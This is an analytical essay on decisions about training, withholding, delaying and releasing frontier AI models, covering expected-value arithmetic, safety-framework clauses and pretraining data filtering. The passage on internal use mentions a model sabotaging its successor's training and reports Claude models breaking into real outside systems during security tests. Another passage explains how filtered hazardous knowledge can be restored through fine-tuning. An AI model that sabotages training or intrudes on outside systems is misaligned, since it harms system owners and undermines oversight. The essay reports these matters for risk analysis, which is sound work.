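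Extending a trend line can produce badly wrong forecasts. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's figure was 93 days, on a related index from the same testing firm. Mozilla found that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Extending both rates would close the gap in about 11 months. A range of three to seven months for the gap, checked again before each decision, is easier to defend.

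Even a correctly measured lag may underestimate how long followers would take to match a model that a company withholds. Researchers measure the lag from the date the closed model becomes publicly available, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Followers can also distil a hosted model, which they could not do if nobody outside the company could use it.

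### What a lag of months does to the value of withholding

At *p* = 0.15, the board's hosted release to everyone was worth −20, so withholding looked better by 20. Now assume that the benefit of 100 and the possible harm of 800 build up evenly over two years, and that the release adds nothing for a group of people once they can get an equally good substitute.

| When a substitute arrives | Benefit added by release | Expected harm added | Release minus withholding |
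|---|---|---|---|
| Not within two years | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| After 4 months for everyone | 16.7 | 20 | −3.3 |
| After 4 months for attackers, 12 for other users | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| After 12 months for attackers, 4 for other users | 16.7 | 60 | −43.3 |

A short lag makes the decision matter less, but doesn't reverse it if the lag is the same for everyone. Withholding is no longer worth zero, however, because the world gets the substitute even if the company withholds. In the second row, the world gets it for 20 months, which is worth −16.7.

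Attackers and other users may wait different lengths of time for a substitute, and that difference can reverse the decision. If attackers can steal weights or buy access through middlemen while small hospitals cannot, withholding the model mostly delays the hospitals. If a rival opens a well-guarded hosted service, ordinary users get a substitute immediately while attackers must wait for open weights, so withholding is worth more than it first seemed. A company that uses its rival's launch date for both groups will miss this difference.

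Commey builds a model around this difference. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model would give the group an ability worth *q*, release adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) at that date. For attackers who need six months on average to find a substitute (λ = 2), release adds about 14% of *q* after a year. If they need a year on average, it adds 37%. For amateurs, who might never find a substitute, it adds nearly all of *q*. In another of Commey's cases, defenders find substitutes faster than skilled attackers (λ = 1.5 against 0.2), and after a year release adds 3.7 times as much ability for the attackers as for the defenders.

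A company can use the decision model to work out what to measure, but not to decide what to choose. Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping the AI model behind controlled access came out best in 18% of them. That share varied between 8% and 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of the assumptions.

### When every developer points at the others

Suppose two companies have the same model, and releasing it has a value of −20 for the world whether one or both of them release it. Each expects the other to release it, calculates that its own release would add almost no harm, and releases it too. Their arithmetic is correct, but each treats the other's decision as fixed, and together they cause the harm that each counted as part of the baseline.

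The same thing can happen slowly. Suppose attackers with the best available tools succeed 10% of the time, and each new release raises that rate by two percentage points. After ten releases, they would succeed 30% of the time, although every developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of two percentage points.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. Citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they warn that small increases in risk can compound across successive releases and become substantial, even when each release looks acceptable. They ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. They also tie the threshold to society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which a rival's release does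 not by itself change.

However, the framework also bases scrutiny on a model's distance from the closed frontier. Models beyond it get the most intensive testing and outside audits, and models well below it get lighter treatment. Since the frontier keeps advancing, a model could qualify for lighter treatment this year with abilities that would have required a full audit last year. Z.AI publishes open-weight models that trail the frontier, so it has an interest in this rule.

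Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one company can change. If the tenth developer withholds its model, attackers succeed 28% of the time instead of 30%, and the developer can't undo the nine earlier releases. To show the total, developers could also report the increase over the tools available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. The tenth developer would report a marginal increase of two percentage points and a total increase of 20. Benefits and defences also accumulate, so the total doesn't prove that the tenth release is wrong, but a regulator would see from it that the series of releases needs attention.

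### Clauses that relax safeguards

Some companies' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause for cases where a rival passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The stated reason was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the U.S. government to regulate.

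The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards burden users and protect nobody if attackers can use another company's model instead. But the least careful developer could then set the standard. OpenAI's last condition stops a company's safeguards from becoming weaker than its rival's, but every company could still settle just above the weakest. Whether attackers have an alternative also depends on how the rival released its model, since a rival can repair or withdraw a careless hosted service within days. A clause would be safer if it applied only while attackers had a lasting substitute for the specific dangerous ability, and if the old safeguards returned once they no longer did. Zhang observes that it is unclear whether companies' safety commitments would hold under pressure, and these clauses permit a company under pressure to loosen them.

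### How the most optimistic developer decides for all

A rival may release first because it has underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people with the same good intentions can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own estimate of its value. The step then happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

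Suppose that publishing a model's weights has a true value of −10, and that developers' estimates follow a bell curve centered on that value with a standard deviation of 10. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly estimating a positive value. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. Once one has published, the others add almost no risk by doing the same, so they can justify following.

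Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by sharing their evidence, taking a vote, or acting only if their own estimate exceeds a higher threshold. In the example, if each of the five developers published only when its estimate was above 8.3, the chance of a mistaken release would return to 16%. This threshold would rarely prevent a release that was really worth +10, since the chance that at least one of the five would publish is still over 98%.

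It is a strong assumption that developers make independent errors. They use many of the same benchmarks, so they will often be wrong together, and adding more developers then makes less difference. The curse matters most for open weights, because one company's publication is permanent and reaches everyone. If any one party can block a release, the problem is reversed, and the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate.

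### Choosing between two baselines

A company can assume that others will release anyway, or that others will hold back too. The first assumption is defensible if a comparable model is already available to the same attackers or has a firm release date, and if the company's own restraint would not change that. Axios reports that Chinese labs are pressing ahead with open-weight models tuned for cyber tasks while some American labs slow their releases. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models doesn't cover open models so far. But a company with the most capable model can't say that attackers already have an equivalent. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

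The second assumption suits anyone choosing a rule for many developers, such as a government or an industry body, because the rule itself changes what those developers do. A single company can use it if only a few rivals could match the model and those rivals have made commitments the company can check. Z.AI showed some restraint with GLM-5.3, giving it to vetted security partners first and publishing the full weights only after completing safety evaluations. But this only delayed the release, so a company that expects its rivals to hold back should also ask how long they will do so.

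Most companies will be somewhere between the two and should estimate the probability that rivals will release. In the third row of the table, withholding is worth −50 if rivals release and 0 if they don't, while release is worth −20 either way. Withholding is therefore better if the chance that rivals release after the company withholds is below 40%. If the company puts this chance at 50% but could lower it to 30% by announcing its decision and sharing its test results with rivals, withholding would be worth −15 and become the better choice.

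## What can be chosen before and during training?

Earlier choices about a model's size, its training text and the security of the servers that store it determine what a board can do when it votes on release. For example, a company that trained its model on detailed virology papers can't publish weights trained without them, while a company that left the papers out has no full version to offer a vaccine laboratory. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore advise developers to analyse, before development starts, the training decisions that nobody can revise once the weights are public.

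The European Union has a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, signatories may develop a model, make it available on the market or use it only if they judge the risks acceptable. A company can make each of these three decisions separately. It could, for example, finish a model and let its researchers use it but not sell it. By the time a board votes on release, the company has usually approved development and often internal use as well.

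### Alternatives to a full training run

Before it starts a full-scale run, a company has at least six other options, several of which it can combine.

| Option | What it costs | What it prevents | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not train | All the benefits of the model | All harm from the model, including harm after a theft | Training later, perhaps with better methods |
| Train a smaller model | Some ability at most tasks | Dangers that appear only in larger models | Any form of release, and a larger run later |
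| Leave out hazardous material | A little computing, and some knowledge of neighbouring subjects | Much of the hazardous knowledge | Any form of release with less danger, but no full version for vetted users without more training |
| Scale up in steps | Time and staff for tests at each step | Training far past a danger before anyone notices | Stopping, changing course or continuing after each test |
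| Strengthen security first | Money, and a later start | Some thefts of the weights | Any form of release |
| Train for internal use only | Sales, and the benefits to outside users | Misuse by customers | Release later, or deletion |

The right size for a model depends partly on how the company plans to release it. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between what they will do with safeguards intact and what they can do once the safeguards are removed. A company that plans to publish the weights should therefore judge a proposed size by what the model could do without safeguards, and may choose a smaller model than a company that plans to host its own.

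A company can scale up in steps by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and testing each one before continuing. An earlier draft of the EU code, quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, suggested a test at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. A model that uses 64 times as much as the last one would then need three to six tests. Inference Magazine objects that finding out what a model can do is no longer cheap or quick. Under the final code, companies choose their own trigger points, such as a date, an amount of computing or a stage of development, and may use lighter tests there, including automated ones. The code requires a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

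Light tests can miss things, and a half-trained model may appear less able than the finished model will be because it hasn't been through post-training. A checkpoint is useful only if a bad result can stop the run. All three company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development if safeguards are not good enough.

### Working backwards from the release

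A decision tree shows how these choices depend on one another. Suppose a company can train on all its data, train without the hazardous material, or not train. Training costs 30 with or without that material, in the same invented units as before. After training, a perfect test shows whether the model is dangerous, and the board then hosts the model for everyone or withholds it.

- **Train on all the data (cost 30)**
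  - The test finds the model safe (80% chance): release is worth 100, withholding 0.
  - The test finds it dangerous (20% chance): release is worth −700, withholding 0.
- **Leave out the hazardous material (cost 30)**
  - The test finds the model safe (95% chance): release is worth 80, withholding 0.
  - The test finds it dangerous (5% chance): release is worth −720, withholding 0.
- **Do not train:** 0.

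The company has to decide what it would do after each test result before it can calculate what training is worth. It would release a safe model and withhold a dangerous one. Training on all the data is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 30 = 50, and training on the filtered data is worth 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 − 30 = 46. If the company instead assumed that it would release whatever it trained, training on all the data would appear to be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 700 − 30 = −90, and the company would reject a project worth 50.

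Working backwards also shows that the best choice depends heavily on the board's future behaviour. Let *r* be the chance that the board releases a model that the test found dangerous. The full run is then worth 50 − 140*r* and the filtered run 46 − 36*r*. The filtered run is the better choice if *r* is above about 4%, and the full run is worse than not training if *r* is above about 36%. The filtered run is still worth 10 even if the board releases every model found dangerous.

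Checkpoints add a little value to the full run. A perfect test at the halfway point would save the remaining cost of 15 in the 20% of cases where the model is dangerous, for an average saving of 3 minus the cost of the test.

### How developers leave material out

The filtered run looks good in the example because the filter cuts the chance of danger from 20% to 5%. Whether a real filter could do this depends on how well it finds hazardous text and how easily someone can teach the model the material the filter removed.

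In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without. They first had another language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous topics. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents for the main phase of training passed. The program searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's companion post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*.

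The researchers tried two ways of handling the documents that the program caught. The strong filter removed them all. The two-stage version, which they used only for the last phase of training, removed just those that a small classifier scored as hazardous. This cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

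O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless article may contain one hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Removing tokens slightly reduced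 knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject, but didn't affect knowledge of other sciences. If hazardous virology were filtered out, the loss of neighbouring knowledge would probably affect people such as vaccine researchers.

Results for more realistic hazards are less dramatic. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports that removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful abilities. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has said that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that companies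 are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how much a company left out.

### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can fine-tune it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of text on hazardous topics. Their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

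*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the harder part. The test and documents they used, along with similar sets for other hazards, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur but is unlikely to stop a state laboratory.

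The filter gives much less protection when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences from a public database, leaving out those from viruses. The filter weakened predictions about viral proteins more in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance almost completely, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

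Other researchers are trying to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that worsened the model's predictions of medical text. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost performance as with filtering alone. Nobody has shown that this holds for frontier models and real hazards. If it did, the cost of an attack would rise from tens of dollars to perhaps thousands.

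A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied while it is running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles how a model processes harmful text, made them much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a way of confining knowledge to parameters that developers can delete, and reports that this method is probably also vulnerable to information supplied while the model is running.

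This weakness matters less if the user could have found and read the passage anyway, and more if the hard part is combining many passages into a plan, since a model that reasons well can help with that even if it learned none of the facts in training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting its own model could use the same property by training a filtered model and connecting it to a library of sensitive documents only when a vetted user is asking.

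With data filtering, a company that wants one version for the public and another for virologists has to pay for more training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, which adds small modules to the network and trains each one mainly on a single sensitive subject, such as virology or cyber security. The company can then switch off a module for the public and leave it on for vetted users. In their test, one training run produced five versions at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. The versions with modules removed resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models.

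A company has to decide on these modules before training starts, because it can't sort the knowledge into them afterwards. The method is still experimental. The largest model trained with it had five billion parameters, and Anthropic, which worked on the research, has not used the method in any Claude model. Anthropic adds that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Finding software flaws may be one such ability, since it draws on the same skills as fixing them.

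### A model that nobody releases

In the decision tree, withholding a dangerous model was worth 0. That is too optimistic, because a trained model can do harm before it is released, or even if it is never released.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes two main sources of danger inside a company. Employees or contractors may misuse or steal a model, and the model itself may take harmful actions, such as sabotaging the training of its successor. Staff often have more powerful access than customers will ever get. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), companies often use internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let models change experimental code or launch training runs.

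Testing carries risks too. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models, including an early checkpoint and an internal research model, broke into real outside systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

Keeping a model internal does little to protect its weights from outside thieves. Delaney and colleagues think they are probably no easier to steal than the weights of a model the company hosts for the public, and possibly harder. But the weights exist in both cases, so signatories of the EU code promise to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The code lets them raise security in stages as the model becomes more capable, and doesn't require them to protect a model weaker than one already available for download.

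Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals a dangerous model the company has withheld, and that the theft would cause harm of 2,000, the same as for open weights in the earlier example. The value of the full run then falls by 0.2 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 40, from 50 to 10, while the value of the filtered run falls by only 10, from 46 to 36. If better security costs 10 and reduces the chance of theft to 2%, it raises the value of the full run from 10 to 32 but lowers the value of the filtered run from 36 to 34. A company that trains on everything therefore has a much stronger reason to improve its security first, although a real company would also want better security to protect its trade secrets.

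Rules for internal use are recent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. Delaney and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies must follow the plans they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans.

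### Do training costs make refusal unlikely?

Some people argue that the real decision is whether to train, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will release it. If they are right, *r* in the decision tree is close to 1.

The money already spent shouldn't affect the decision to release. Once the company has paid the training cost of 30, it has lost that sum whether or not it releases the model, so releasing a dangerous model is still 700 worse than withholding it. Continuing a project because of the money already spent on it is called the sunk-cost fallacy.

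A company can become more willing to release a model after training it without making any mistake. Suppose training costs 30 and release would be worth 20. Before training, the project is worth 20 − 30 = −10, so the company should not start. If it starts anyway, perhaps because it expected a better model, the 30 is already spent when it decides whether to release. Release is then worth 20 and withholding is worth 0, so it should release. Release can therefore be the right choice even when the project was not worth starting, so a company that doubts a model's value should say so before training.

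The evidence on what AI companies do comes from a few cases. Models seem to spend less time inside a company before release than they used to. Delaney and colleagues report roughly six months for GPT-4, whereas outside testers had about three weeks with GPT-5. Growing pressure to launch could explain the difference, but so could faster testing, and OpenAI may have had GPT-5 for longer than the testers did.

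Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company finishing an expensive model and declining to sell it widely. Staff had an early version from late February 2026, and in April the company gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general commercial release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic still did not have to write off the cost, since it could use the model itself and share it with partners. In June, it announced a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards.

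Delaney and colleagues expect that companies could become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because release would help competitors. A company that had paid to train such a model would then have a reason to use it heavily in-house, where fewer outsiders can examine it.

We can't estimate from these cases how often companies refuse. Outsiders rarely hear about models that companies abandon before announcing them, so the public record may make refusal look rarer than it is. The record also contains few models that a company's own tests found too dangerous to release in any form, which is the situation *r* describes. A company planning a run can't look up a reliable figure for *r*, but in the example, a 4% doubt about its future board is enough for it to prefer the filtered model.

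## When is it worth waiting?

A company with a finished model can also delay its release. The people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime, so the company should know what it will gain by waiting.

A developer may wait to learn more about the model, for example by testing whether attackers could misuse it, or to build safeguards against a danger it already suspects. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident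 had prompted the delay, according to ABC News's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A company may also wait for society to prepare. A head start for defenders can let software makers fix flaws before attackers get a model that finds them. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) lists slower preparations, including spending on education, social security and cyber security, and creating a time-stamped archive of historical records to help people expose later forgeries. A company can't do most of this itself, so the delay helps only if other people know about it and use the time.

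### Option value

The theory of when to wait comes largely from environmental economics. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but they can't restore the forest once they build it. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the same idea that year.

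Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. To apply it to a model, let *R* be what release would be worth after the wait. *R* depends on facts the company doesn't yet know, such as whether the model is dangerous. Withholding is worth 0. If the company learns nothing while it waits, it will release if the average value of *R*, written E[*R*], is positive. If it learns the facts, it can release only when *R* itself is positive. The difference is the value of information:

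value of information = E[max(*R*, 0)] − max(E[*R*], 0).

This is never negative, because the company can always ignore what it learns. Let *c* be the cost of delay, meaning what the company would lose by waiting if it learned nothing. The company should wait if

value of information > *c*.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule: a business should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

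In the earlier example, open weights had a benefit of 130 and a possible harm of 2,000. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 5%, publishing now is worth 130 − 0.05 × 2,000 = 30. If the company could wait for a perfect test, the delay would reduce the benefit to 110, but the company would publish only in the 95% of cases where the model is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. Without the test, publishing after the same delay would be worth only 110 − 100 = 10, so the value of information is 94.5. The loss from delay is 20. Waiting is better by 74.5, even though publishing now has a positive expected value.

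Economists use "option value" for both of these figures. Arrow and Fisher's measure, often called quasi-option value, is 94.5. In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare a now-or-never choice with one that the firm can postpone. That comparison gives 74.5 here. The two measures differ in this example by the cost of delay, although Fisher argues that they are equivalent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a 2014 proof that they are related but distinct. Readers of a risk assessment should check whether the analyst has already subtracted the cost of delay from the option value.

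For a test that misses a share *m* of dangerous models but never fails a safe one, the company should wait if

*p* × (1 − *m*) × (*H* − *B*) > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of danger, *H* the harm and *B* the benefit after the delay. This version applies if publishing untested after the wait would still be worth something. With the figures above, waiting is worthwhile unless the test misses more than about 79% of dangerous models. A test that also fails some safe models is worth less.

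Economists have few estimates of how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what the average person would pay for the improvement.

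The theory is also simplest for all-or-nothing choices. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of the theory's conclusions need modifying when people can choose how far to go, as a company can with a staged release.

### When the company can withdraw the model

A company has less reason to wait if it can take the model back. In the worked example, being able to cut off access reduced the possible harm of a hosted release from 800 to 400. At a 5% chance of danger, releasing now is worth 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 80, more than the 76 from testing first with a perfect test. At 10%, testing first is better, by 72 to 60. The two options are equal at 6.25%.

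But withdrawing access doesn't undo what people have already done with the model. If one user could cause most of the harm in an afternoon, the company should treat even a hosted release as irreversible.

### Delay or gradual adoption?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a whole economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, which do more damage the better it has become, and an industry that has switched may be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, even if few industries have switched.

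Under these assumptions, industries should switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of a disaster at 20%, the average time before it happens at 20 years, and the chance that an industry can't switch back at 50%. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, but almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

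A faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption for two reasons. It can do more damage, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. The second reason depends on treating society as a single household that lives forever, whereas a patient who dies in year 10 gains nothing from the growth in year 60.

If the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse, and that early experiments might be justified if people learn from using the technology.

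Gans examines that last possibility in a two-period model where people can discover the harm only through use, so waiting teaches them nothing. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 100 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 400, and that people value the second period 90% as much as the first. With a 30% chance of harm, full adoption is worth 100 − 120 = −20 in the first period. But people then learn whether the technology is safe, and they keep it only if it is. That makes the second period worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63, so adopting now is worth −20 + 63 = 43 overall.

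People should be more cautious about adopting a technology if they can't reverse the decision. With a 20% chance of harm, the same figures give an optimal first-period adoption level of about 69%, compared with 100% if adoption is reversible. If a laboratory can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology, people no longer have to use it early to learn whether it is harmful.

The case for waiting depends on how well tests can reveal the danger before release. Testers can find out whether a model can break into computer networks, but they will find it much harder to predict how a model will change the way pupils learn, because teachers and pupils will adapt to it. Gans gives education as an example of a field where laboratory tests may mislead.

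*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a compromise in which a developer tries its system on a limited group before deciding on full release. The paper recommends releasing the system to everyone immediately if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit, and otherwise running a trial, followed by release or withdrawal. In its formula, a trial with *n* users produces useful information with probability (*n*/*k*)^α, where *k* is the number of users needed to make this certain and α is less than 1. If *k* is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 100 users has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance.

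Guerreiro and colleagues find that unregulated developers release too widely, because they are optimistic and bear little of the harm to others. Taxes on harm don't fully correct this, since a regulator can't observe how optimistic a developer is. They therefore want the regulator to decide whether a trial is necessary and then use the results to decide whether to allow full release.

This result depends on being able to withdraw the system after the trial. If the first release is permanent, the trial has no value in the model. The model also omits the fixed costs of running a trial, which would make some systems not worth testing. And a trial reveals a danger only if its users encounter it, so a trial with cooperative volunteers may show little about what criminals would do.

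### Do mandatory waiting periods backfire?

A government could require every developer to wait before release. Qi (2026), in the preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that this would lower the quality of models. Qi assumes that two companies compete to release first because the first gets a larger share of the market, and that more development time makes a model both better and safer. The required wait runs from a company's announcement that its model is ready until the release, and development stops at the announcement. Qi concludes that companies would announce earlier by the length of the wait and release a less developed model on the same date as they would have without the rule.

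In Qi's numerical example, companies release at time 0.38, when quality is about 32% of the maximum. The best release time for society would be 2.64. Qi also finds that a mandatory wait of 0.19 would reduce quality to about 17%.

However, this doesn't follow from Qi's own equations. A company that announces at time *a* and waits for a period Δ receives

e^(−*r*(*a* + Δ)) × value of the model at time *a* × market share,

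where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future. The wait multiplies every possible payoff of both companies by the same number, e^(−*r*Δ). That can't change which announcement date is best, so they still announce at 0.38, and they release the same model 0.19 later. Premature release does more harm than good in Qi's example, so postponing it leaves society slightly better off.

The assumption that development stops during the wait also matters. Qi says that if companies could keep working during that time, they would release better models. This is true only if companies can't announce a model before they are ready to release it. Otherwise they could announce at 0.19, keep working, and release at 0.38, as they would without the rule.

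| Assumption | Announcement | Release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | 0.38 | 0.38 | 32% |
| Development stops: Qi's conclusion | 0.19 | 0.38 | 17% |
| Development stops: result of Qi's equations | 0.38 | 0.57 | 32% |
| Development continues, and companies announce only when ready | 0.38 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Development continues, and companies can announce early | 0.19 | 0.38 | 32% |

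Quality could still fall if the rule covered only some companies. A company would have to submit its model earlier to match the release date of a foreign rival that didn't have to wait. Regulators would also find it hard to let development continue during the review, because test results apply to the version tested. They could reduce this problem by letting companies add safeguards during the review and then testing those safeguards.

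Qi's model also leaves out the main reason for a waiting period, which is to learn something during it. Qi accepts that a review could be worthwhile if it screened out bad AI models, but prefers a minimum quality standard, which companies can't meet by announcing early.

### Delays that buy nothing

If a company has no test planned and nobody is building safeguards or preparing, it loses value by waiting and gains nothing. In the open-weights example, waiting without a test is worth 10, compared with 30 for publishing now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models businesses deciding whether to adopt AI, similarly distinguishes between waiting and running a pilot. A business that waits can watch the technology improve, but it needs a pilot to learn how AI would work in its own organisation.

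A test is also worthless if no result would change the decision. If the board would publish even after the model failed, waiting for the test is again worth only 10. Before the test begins, the company can check for this by asking the board which result would stop the release.

A rival may also close the gap before the results arrive. Suppose that benefits and harms build up evenly over two years, and that the rival publishes equally capable weights after two months, while the test is still running. Publishing now would then add only two months of benefits and harms, worth 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, and publishing after the test would add nothing. Waiting therefore loses 2.5 if the rival publishes first and gains 74.5 if it doesn't, so the company should wait unless it is about 97% sure that the rival will publish first.

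That calculation counts benefits and harms to everyone. A company may lose far more than 2.5 if its rival takes customers who never come back, so it may rush even when waiting would be better for the world. According to Qi, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing. In the example, however, restraint helps if the rivals need longer than the test takes.

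### Who pays for a delay

Delay harms particular people. Suppose a model would help doctors prevent 50 deaths a month, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and would cause 10,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths from releasing it untested is 500. Each month of testing finds some of the possible dangers, but fewer than the month before.

| Month of testing | Share of dangerous models newly caught | Expected deaths avoided | Deaths the model could have prevented that month |
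|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 20% | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 5% | 25 | 50 |

The company should test for two or three months and then release the model if it has passed. A fourth month of testing would lead to more deaths than it prevented. But if doctors could use another model that prevented 40 of the 50 deaths, each month of delay would lead to only 10 deaths, and the fourth month would be worthwhile.

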